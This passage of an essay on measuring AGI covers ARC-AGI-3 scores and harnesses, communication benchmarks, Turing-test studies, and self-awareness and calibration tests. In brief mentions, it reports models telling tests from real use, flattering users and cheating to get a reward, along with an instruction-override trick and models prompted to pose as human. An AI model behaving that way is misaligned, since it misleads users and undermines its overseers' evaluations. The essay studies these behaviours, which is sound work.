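The foundation changed two rules in April 2026. The formula's human baseline had been the second-best of about ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. It is now the median of the people who completed that level. The cap also rose from 1 to 1.15, so very efficient play on one level can make up for slightly inefficient play on another, although the total still can't exceed 100%. (The paper's formula applies the new cap before squaring, which would allow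 1.32, but its text gives the maximum as 1.15.) ARC Prize says the changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

### From under 1% to 100%

In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. Scores then rose very quickly. The standard harness in the table gives every company's model the same minimal software, while a provider's harness uses features of that company's own service.

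| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

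In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports the standard-harness scores for October and November, which the foundation released on December 4. ARC Prize's own list gives 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but the lower figure evidently came from the standard one.

The reason models did so badly at first is unclear, but they may have struggled to see the games. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games in short strings of text, and people no longer needed fewer steps than models. But five games is a small sample, and text could not reproduce all of the spatial logic.

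Other evidence suggests that vision was not the main problem. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, so it could read the grid well enough. Alberto, drawing on ARC Prize's analysis, writes that GPT-5.6 Sol almost always figured out how a game worked but failed to turn this knowledge into a long plan. It is hard to carry out a long plan without remembering it, so how the harness handled memory may have mattered a lot.

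### Astra's two scores

With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra can carry notes from one move to the next but loses the rest of its reasoning. The harness behind the 99.9% score, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls a Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

The adapter improved Astra's score much more than extra reasoning did. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score on the standard harness from 38.6% to 62.7%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

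The argument for the higher score is that it measures the system people use. Human players are allowed to remember what they were thinking a few seconds ago. OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), arguing that agents work best when they remember what they have done.

Chollet largely accepted this. In March the foundation had planned to exclude all harnesses from its official scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded to OpenAI by saying settings are fair if they are available to all customers and nobody developed them for the benchmark. Harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark are still not allowed.

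Custom harnesses can raise scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but the gains may not carry over to other games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on these games from 13% to 95% by having it write each game's rules as a program and test them. Duke's harness did not help Opus 4.6 on a different game, where the model still scored 0%.

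The argument for using the lower score is that companies offer different features, so their adapters make comparisons less fair. Chollet acknowledges "a potential parity issue" but would accept it if the settings and costs are public. The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but loses by 2 points when the scores come from the companies' own setups.

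Constantin is right that the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% is misleading, because the two models used different harnesses. But the headline claim that Astra's score came from the harness and "not the model" goes too far. On the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol. When OpenAI gave Sol the same kind of memory features, Sol reached only 38.3%. OpenAI says these features tripled Sol's score, which fits its 13% on the public games better than its 7.8% on the private ones. The 38.3% therefore probably came from the public games, which are easier, and Astra did far better on the harder private games.

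The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. The 99.9% result is more relevant for judging whether a system has human-level abilities, because the adapter is a general feature that stayed the same from game to game.

### Fewer moves than people

In a run with a custom adapter at maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels it completed (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). On average, it needed 51.7% fewer moves per level.

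This is more impressive than beating the median person, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. But the people had little reason to save moves. They earned $5 for solving a game, however many moves they took, and trying something is often quicker for a person than thinking about it. Some of them would surely have used fewer moves if the foundation had paid them to.

The score also measures only one kind of efficiency, because a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid people about $20. The 96% figure is good evidence that Astra needs less trial and error than people do in these games, but it doesn't show that Astra learns with fewer resources overall.

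Constantin reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after Astra's launch. ARC Prize's results seem to have held up, since it still listed Astra at 99.95% in late November.

### Whether the games were still new

A perfect score is weaker evidence of versatility if the model trained on similar games. The format had been public for months when the high scores came, and developers had good reason to prepare for it. The foundation tried to prevent this by making the private games differ from the public ones, but a developer could still generate thousands of new games with hidden rules to train on.

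The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre.

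Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that a bad result on one unusual game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. His point is fair, and Ning agrees that Opus 5 improved on Witness overall. The most likely explanation is a mix of broader ability and practice with the format. Witness is a less obvious target for developers, so scores on tests like it deserve more weight than another point on ARC-AGI-3.

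Systems built for the benchmark can also do well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, using software that runs offline. A high score is therefore not enough to identify AGI unless the judge knows that nobody specially prepared the system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that the ARC tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

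### Why a perfect score is not proof

ARC Prize itself does not treat saturation of the benchmark as proof of AGI because, Buntz reports, the games are bounded and deterministic. A bounded game has a limited set of moves and a definite end. In a deterministic game, the same move in the same situation always has the same result, so a player can trust a rule after testing it once or twice. At work, by contrast, the same sales pitch can succeed one day and fail the next for reasons nobody discovers.

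The games also contain no conversation and no other people with their own plans. Each game has a hidden goal, and the screen shows when the player has reached it. A person starting a business has to choose a goal and may not know for years whether it was a good one. Buntz contrasts the games with an experiment in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 to do research. The agents ran experiments and wrote papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected the results.

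In April, ARC Prize wrote that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human", and it presented the gap on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that AGI had not arrived. Five months later, the gap had closed, but ARC Prize still didn't declare AGI. It was not necessarily moving the goalposts, because its definition requires a system to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 135 games cover very few of those skills. Success on them is therefore not enough to establish AGI, even if failure could count against it.

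The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. As with Hassabis's relativity test, a system's failure would mean little if ordinary people would fail too.

### Learning that lasts

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills over time without losing the old ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* describes a proposal by Steinbauer and colleagues in which continual learning is one of six pillars of efficient general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 leaves it out by design, because each game measures a player's first encounter with a new set of rules.

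Training a language model adjusts the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and those numbers normally stay fixed once people start using it. What the model works out during a game exists only in the text and stored reasoning that the harness supplies. The adapter preserves this from move to move, but it doesn't turn a solved game into lasting skill. This explains why Forrester saw Astra forget between sessions. Saved notes could preserve a rule such as "the red bar rotates the square" more easily than the judgment that experts gain from hundreds of slightly different cases and often can't put into words.

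Evaluators could test lasting learning by bringing people and AI systems back to the same kind of game a week later. They would measure the share of actions saved:

saving = 1 − (actions on return ÷ actions the first time)

A player that needed 200 actions the first time and 50 on return would have used 75% fewer. The later games should share hidden rules with the earlier ones but have new layouts, so that a player can't succeed by repeating its old moves. Evaluators should also give the later games to a fresh copy of the AI system. If that copy also needed only 50 actions, the improvement would have come from easier games, not from learning.

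## Testing communication in context

A system could win every game in ARC-AGI-3 without understanding anyone, because nobody in those games speaks. Most jobs depend on conversation, in which people leave out much of what they mean and rely on the listener to fill it in. The listener needs at least five abilities to do this.

| Ability | Example | What the listener has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving references | "I took the cake out of the box and threw it away." | "It" is probably the box |
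| Hearing what is implied | "Is Ana coming tonight?" "She has an exam tomorrow." | Ana probably isn't coming |
| Tracking what others know | "Don't mention the party to Sam." | Sam doesn't know about the party |
| Keeping shared ground | "Book the same place as last time." | Which place both people remember |
| Repairing misunderstandings | "No, I meant the Tuesday after." | Which parts of the plan now have to change |

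Models that are good at one ability used in contextual communication are usually, but not always, good at the others. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long dialogues, measured six related abilities, and the correlations between models' rankings on any two of them ranged from 0.47 to 0.90. A judge should therefore test each ability separately.

### What a word refers to

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the listener has to know how objects fit inside one another. Researchers call such pairs Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published one in 1972.

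Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed Winograd schemas as an alternative to the Turing test in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). The score is the percentage of pronouns that a system resolves correctly, and guessing gets 50%. The best program in a 2016 competition scored 58%. Three years later, language models reached about 90%, not far below human scores.

At that point, scores on the schemas were too high to separate good models. The best-known collection was also small and public, so its answers could end up in training data. Some schemas also give the answer away through their vocabulary. In "The lion ate the zebra because it was a predator", a program can choose the lion just because "lion" and "predator" often appear together in text. Evaluators can make the test harder by giving credit only when a system gets both versions of a pair right, which lowers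 the expected score from guessing to 25%.

References are harder to resolve in long conversations. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, when the user meant something from much earlier, models often picked something plausible that had come up more recently. The best model scored 77.2% overall.

### What is implied but not said

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in 1975 how people can mean more than they say. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes being truthful, clear and relevant. When a reply seems irrelevant, they look for a meaning that would make it relevant. For example, if Ana is invited out tonight and replies that she has an exam, the listener infers that the exam is her reason for staying home.

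In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2023), Laura Ruis and colleagues tested whether language models understand indirect replies by having them translate each reply into "yes" or "no". For example, "I wore gloves" means "no" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" People answered about 86% correctly on average, and GPT-4 matched them when it reasoned step by step.

This format leaves out much of the difficulty, because the choice between "yes" and "no" alerts the system that the reply has a hidden meaning. A better test would check whether the system acts on a hint that nobody points out. For example, if a user planning dinner mentions a flight at six the next morning, the system passes if it suggests an early table. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra often has trouble working out what the user wanted. This is only one user's impression, but it concerns this kind of unprompted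 inference, which the yes-or-no test can't measure.

### What the other person knows

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it? Most children answer correctly from about the age of four. Evaluators also ask where the marble really is, to check that a wrong answer doesn't come from losing track of the story.

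In another version, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam can't see inside, so Sam should expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 got this right, but Tomer Ullman showed in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) that it gave the same answer when the bag was transparent.

The model had probably learned the usual answer to a familiar kind of story. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) raises the same worry about puzzles that closely resemble published ones, and reports that GPT-4 scored only 60% on a set of questions called ToMi. Still, a wrong answer about the transparent bag does not prove that a model can't reason about beliefs, because the model may have overlooked the word "transparent". Evaluators can check this by asking whether Sam can see the popcorn.

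Michal Kosinski used stricter scoring in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each of the 40 tasks had eight versions, including some in which the person in the story knew the truth, and a model had to get all eight right. Someone guessing between two answers each time would solve one task in 256 on average. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

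A model can also identify what someone believes but fail to use that information. The story about Mary and the moldy Pringles comes from *SimpleToM* (2024), a benchmark by Yuling Gu and colleagues. Models usually identified that Mary didn't know about the mold, but they often failed to predict that she would pay for the can. Using the information matters more in conversation than answering the false-belief question, because a speaker has to choose words to suit what the listener knows.

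A model can also fail because it is too cautious. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people. In one story, a guest insults some curtains that the host has just bought. When the researchers asked whether the guest knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that it couldn't tell from the story. When they asked whether it was more likely that the guest knew or didn't know, GPT-4 almost always chose correctly, so its answers to the original question had made it look less capable than it was.

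All these models are now old, and newer ones probably do better, but a high score on a published puzzle could come from memory.

### Keeping shared ground

As people talk, they build up common ground, the things that both know and know the other knows. In a 1986 experiment by Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, one person described a set of abstract figures so that another could put them in order, and each pair did this six times. Speakers used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the last, when a phrase such as "the ice skater" was enough.

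In *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024), Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi gave AI models a similar task. Some models could follow a partner's increasingly short descriptions, but they didn't shorten their own unless the researchers pushed them to. This is a minor failing in an assistant, since long descriptions still work, but it suggests that the models weren't tracking what their partner no longer needed to hear.

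Other tests focus on memory. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes a benchmark that covers four abilities: following an instruction from early in the conversation, using a fact the user mentioned earlier, avoiding self-contradiction, and editing the right version of a document. An AI judge grades the answers. The update replaced the judge with one whose grades match human ratings more closely, and revised about 54 tasks, partly to make them less ambiguous. So scores from before and after the update are hard to compare.

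### The same task, whole or in pieces

Models may score lower in long conversations only because the questions are harder. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the conversation from that of question difficulty by giving models the same task either all at once or in pieces.

In one task, the model must work out how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs, making 20 an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the conversational version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one message at a time. The melting is last in the written list of facts. If the model answers before the user mentions the melting, it will answer three hours and then have to abandon that answer.

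The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, using another AI to play the user. The conversations covered six kinds of task, including programming, mathematics and summarizing documents. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the information came in pieces over several messages. Listing all the pieces in one message preserved about 95% of the original performance, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem.

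They repeated each task ten times to find out whether the models had become less capable or just less consistent. They measured aptitude as the 90th percentile score across the repeated runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%, so the models could often still do the task, but much less consistently.

A simulated user who releases one fact at a time is unusually unhelpful. However, the two models that the researchers tested with fewer pieces performed worse even when the instructions were split in only two. The scoring was also generous, because a conversation counted as a success as soon as the model gave a correct answer, even if its earlier answers were wrong. The main limitation for judging AGI is that the researchers did not test people in the assistant's role, so nobody knows how much of the 39% drop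 an ordinary person would also show.

Newer models do only a little better. Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python programming, which suggests that developers can fix the problem where they put in enough effort.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) found a smaller effect when models could search a collection of documents. They tested ten models, most of them fairly small, on 750 factual questions. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when each search used everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. A message such as "it was that person's second film" is almost useless as a search query without the rest of the conversation.

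Two other benchmarks also recorded lower scores later in conversations, but they didn't compare the same question in both forms. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Some of this drop may come from the AI judge, which couldn't see the evidence the model had gathered earlier. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 between the first question and the first follow-up, but follow-up questions may be harder for doctors to answer too.

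The weakness doesn't look like a permanent limit of language models. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained a model to keep a short running summary of the conversation. They trained it only on grade-school math problems presented in pieces, but it also improved on harder mathematics and on questions about long documents.

### Noticing and repairing misunderstandings

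Misunderstandings are normal between people, so communicating well requires noticing them quickly and fixing them. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Mark Dingemanse and colleagues studied informal conversation in 12 languages and found that people ask for repetition or clarification about once every 1.4 minutes.

Laban and colleagues found that models often guess missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then rely on it even after later messages show it is wrong. In one of their experiments, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces of a task in one list, but only 76.6 when it received them one at a time, followed by a complete restatement. It had all the information in both cases, so its earlier answers, or something else in the conversation, must have lowered its score.

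Evaluators could test repair by planting ambiguities. Suppose half of 100 requests contain an ambiguity that affects the answer, such as "book it for Tuesday" when two Tuesdays are possible, and the other half are clear. The score would be

repair score = share of ambiguous requests questioned − share of clear requests questioned.

A system that asks about 40 of the 50 ambiguous requests and 10 of the 50 clear ones scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A system that always asks or never asks scores 0. People should do the same task, because they also sometimes guess when they should ask.

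### Turing's game and its modern version

The Turing test lets an interrogator probe all five abilities at once. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to identify the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

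Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the often-quoted pass mark, fooling 30% of interrogators after five minutes, comes from Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. It would also be a very low bar for the modern version of the test, as the results below show.

Jones and Bergen ran the best-known modern version of the Turing test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Interrogators chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI side by side, both trying to seem human, then chose which one was human. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, and the researchers analyzed 1,023 games. They republished the study with an extra experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

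Some models were told only that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and knows internet culture. The comparison included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators chose each AI as the human.

| AI | Students | Online participants | Combined |
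|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who can't tell the difference would choose the machine as the human half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona much more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people. With a 30% threshold, ELIZA would almost have passed among online participants.

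The persona's success casts doubt on the idea that the test measures intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won because they made mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Turing partly foresaw this. In one of his sample dialogues, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after 30 seconds, receives the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low.

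GPT-4.5's 36% without the persona may be more informative about communication in context than its 73% with it. The basic prompt gave the model the situation and the goal, but the model didn't work out how to behave. The human participants didn't need to be told how a person types in a chat window, though they had the much easier job of being themselves.

### Does the test measure gullibility?

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, calls the Turing test "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence" in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He adds that typed text gives very limited evidence of intelligence, and that what it takes to convince people changes over time.

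The interrogators made mistakes. They picked ELIZA as the human in almost a quarter of its games. Small talk was their most common approach, used in 61% of games, while only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange or used a known trick for making a chatbot ignore its instructions, but few tried either.

However, gullibility can't easily explain a score of 73%. In a two-person test, a gullible interrogator could believe that every machine was human. Here the interrogator has to choose between a human and a machine, so guessing would produce a score near 50%. To score well above that, GPT-4.5 had to match people's expectations of a human better than the humans did. Those expectations can be wrong, though. Jones and Bergen found that some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic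 to be an AI.

Jones and Bergen still consider the test useful alongside other evidence, because interrogators can ask anything and follow up on weak answers, which a fixed benchmark doesn't allow. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues also count it as evidence, but place it in the lowest of three tiers.

Passing the Turing test isn't necessary for AGI, because a very intelligent system might be bad at pretending to be human or refuse to lie. It isn't close to sufficient either, since Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that hardly anyone would call an AGI, was statistically indistinguishable from people in the test. Passing shows that a system can keep up a short, casual conversation.

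### Longer chats and friends as judges

The typical five-minute game contained only eight messages. In the experiment added in 2026, 205 people played 396 15-minute games. Interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human in 59% of its games, Llama 3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

GPT-5's result looks worse than GPT-4.5's, but they are different models, so the longer chats may not be the reason. Llama 3.1 allows a fairer comparison. Its score among online participants fell from 65% in five-minute chats to 56% in fifteen-minute ones. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

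Jones and Bergen suggest a more demanding test, with chats of an hour or more, expert interrogators and rewards for accuracy. A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor already has stricter rules. Each of three judges must interview every candidate for two hours, and Kurzweil wins if a machine passes by 2029.

Wellyanto and colleagues made the test harder in a different way, by using interrogators who knew the person being imitated. Their AI system imitated one of the researchers, drawing on ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted for up to ten minutes with the AI and the real researcher, and correctly identified the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, the interrogators compared the AI with a friend who was impersonating the researcher, and preferred the AI in seven.

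Neither result differs significantly from chance, but with so few rounds, that is very weak evidence that friends can't tell. The 13 correct choices are consistent with a true success rate of about 43% to 82%. The rules also discouraged questions such as what someone had given the interrogator for a birthday, and everyone instead discussed set topics such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. This kept the game from being trivial but removed most of the shared ground that friends have.

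### Building a harder test

To measure communication, a judge should test whether a system can get something done with another person, rather than whether it seems human. Ng's work-based test partly does this, but it measures professional performance. A test of communication would have two strangers work together for several days toward a goal that neither could achieve alone.

For example, one participant has to organize a weekend trip for six people, and a remote partner makes the bookings. The partner is either another person or an AI. The organizer knows what the travelers want, and only the partner can see prices and availability. The organizer writes the messages in their own words, but the evaluators build in several difficulties:

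- On the first day, the organizer learns that one traveler can't climb stairs, which only matters when the partner chooses a hotel on the fourth day.
- Another traveler's dislike of early starts comes up only as a joke.
- Two of the travelers have the same first name.
- On the third day, the dates change, which affects some bookings but not others.

Evaluators score the final bookings by checking whether the trip is within budget, the dates are right and the hotel has an elevator. They give no points for charm or for seeming human, and the AI doesn't have to hide that it is an AI. Human partners can keep notes, and the AI can use its normal memory tools.

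A good planner might succeed despite communicating badly, so the judge also needs to separate the two skills. Laban and colleagues' method works here too. Other copies of the AI, and other people, would get all the travelers' requirements in one clear document. The cost of communication is then

cost = success rate with the full document − success rate through conversation.

An AI would be a better planner than people but a worse communicator if it succeeded 95% of the time with the document and 70% through conversation, while people succeeded 85% and 80% of the time. Its success rate would drop by 25 percentage points, and theirs by only 5.

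The number of pairs matters as well. In a small study, a system can seem to match people just because the results are too noisy to reveal a difference. The judge should decide in advance how much worse than people the AI may be, then collect enough data to rule out a larger gap. If both groups really succeed with probability p and the permitted gap is d, the number of pairs needed in each group is roughly

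n = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d².

The constant 7.84 gives an equally good system an 80% chance of passing, and one that falls short by exactly d only a 2.5% chance. With a success rate of 80% and a permitted gap of 10 percentage points, the judge needs about 250 pairs with a human partner and 250 with an AI. This would take far more work than a five-minute chat, but it is only necessary for systems that have already passed the tests that take less work.

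## Testing self-awareness

People use the word "self-awareness" for at least four things, and a system can have one of them without the others. One is noticing your own uncertainty. For example, a good partner booking hotels for a group notices when they aren't sure whether a hotel has an elevator, and checks.

| Meaning | Example | Does an AGI need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Knowing that it is a language model and cannot make phone calls | Some of it |
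| Metacognition | Recognizing that an answer is a guess, then looking it up | Yes |
| Introspection | Reporting an internal state because of that state, without inferring it from outside evidence | Probably not |
| Conscious experience | Having feelings or a point of view | Not under most definitions |

Goertzel and Pennachin's definition of AGI includes self-understanding, which could mean self-knowledge, metacognition or introspection. Morris and colleagues are more specific and call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality. They exclude consciousness from their criteria because they judge a system only by what it can do.

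One argument for leaving consciousness out of a definition of artificial general intelligence is that any ability it gives a system will already show up in tests of ability. If it gives none, an unconscious system could match people at every task, and there is no reason for a task-based definition to exclude that system.

Burnell and colleagues divide metacognition into knowledge, monitoring and control. A student who knows they are bad at remembering historical dates has metacognitive knowledge. Feeling unsure about a date they have just written is monitoring, and looking it up is control. Burnell and colleagues concede that metacognitive knowledge may just be a special case of knowledge about the world. Monitoring and control are more useful to test because a developer can't supply them as a list of facts.

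### The mirror test

The best-known test of self-awareness comes from research on animals. In *Chimpanzees: Self-Recognition* (1970), the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but later they used it to groom parts of their bodies that they couldn't otherwise see. Gallup then anesthetized them and put red dye, which they couldn't feel, on an eyebrow and an ear, where they could see it only in a mirror. When they woke up and looked in the mirror, they touched the marks. Chimpanzees that had never used a mirror did not, and neither did the monkeys that Gallup tested.

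The mirror test can't be given directly to a language model, which has no face to mark. An evaluator could instead show the model a picture of its own chat window and ask whose it is, but a very simple program could pass by looking for its own name. The model has also been trained on descriptions of the mirror test, whereas Gallup's chimpanzees had no prior knowledge of it. The results are hard to interpret even in animals. Dogs, which rely heavily on smell, usually fail, while the cleaner wrasse, a small fish, has passed some versions.

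Gallup's method is still useful, though. He secretly changed something about the animal and watched to see whether it noticed. Researchers can do the same to a language model by changing its internal activity, as some of the introspection experiments below do.

### Knowing facts about oneself

Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published a test of it, the Situational Awareness Dataset. According to TakeoverBench's *Situational Awareness*, the test has more than 12,000 questions in seven categories. A model may have to recognize text it wrote, predict its own behavior, tell a test from real use, or follow an instruction that depends on knowing what it is.

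TakeoverBench lists scores on a shorter version. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 61%, OpenAI's o1-preview 75% in 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79% in 2025. The newest model listed, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, scored 85%. The scores don't simply follow general ability, since DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model from January 2025, scored only 56%.

A high score on questions about self-knowledge may owe a lot to training. Developers usually teach a model its name, its maker and its limits, so answering questions about them correctly takes little, if any, self-awareness. Accurate self-knowledge still matters for AGI, because an assistant will make bad plans if it is wrong about what it can do, such as whether it can phone a restaurant. It is reasonable to treat basic self-knowledge as necessary for AGI, but it is only weak evidence that a system is an AGI.

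It is harder for a developer to teach a model all its own tendencies, such as how often it gives in to a user who is wrong. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their actual behavior on tests that included flattery, discrimination and cheating to get a reward. The three leading models were not significantly better than six smaller ones at describing themselves. When the models could see the test questions before predicting their behavior, the leading ones scored 0.36 for accuracy and the smaller ones 0.32.

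The leading models' predictions also fitted the smaller models' behavior about as well as they fitted their own. The predictions were no less accurate when the question didn't mention "you". The models seem to have learned how AI assistants usually behave and described themselves that way. People are imperfect judges of their own habits too, so this doesn't disqualify the models from being AGIs. But it is a good reason not to accept a model's account of its own character as evidence.

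### Knowing when an answer is a guess

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When it says it is 70% sure, it should be right about 70% of the time. The usual score for this is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = the mean of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Always claiming to be 50% sure gives a score of 0.25.

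Suppose three systems each answer ten questions and get six right. System A gives its confidence as 90% every time. Its score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33, which is worse than the score for always giving 50%. System B gives 60% every time and scores 0.24. System C gives 90% for its six correct answers and 20% for its four wrong ones, and scores 0.022.

System B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. System C is slightly too cautious, yet it picks out every mistake. The Brier score combines the two qualities:

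Brier score = calibration error − separation + difficulty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the confidence a system states and its success rate at that level. Separation is how much the success rate varies between levels of confidence. Difficulty is a × (1 − a), where a is the share of answers that are right, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three systems.

| System | Calibration error | Separation | Difficulty | Brier score |
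|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| B: always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C: 90% or 20% | 0.022 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.022 |

Separation matters more for AGI. A developer can fix consistent overconfidence afterwards by scaling down the system's stated confidence. Scaling system A's 90% down to 60% would turn it into system B, which still gives the same number for good and bad answers.

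The Brier score also rewards correct answers. A system that answers everything correctly and always claims certainty gets a perfect 0, even if it would have been just as certain of a wrong answer. To compare an AI with people, evaluators should therefore choose questions that both find about equally hard and get wrong often enough to test whether they notice their mistakes.

Training can damage calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before the training that turned it into an assistant, but much less closely afterwards. GPT-5 scored zero for avoiding invented facts on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, partly because it fails to detect gaps in its knowledge.

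*AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a simpler test, in which a model is asked whether it could have answered the previous question correctly and replies yes or no. It replies in a separate turn so that its earlier reasoning influences the judgment less. A yes-or-no answer is easy to score, but it can't distinguish a model that is 55% sure from one that is 99% sure.

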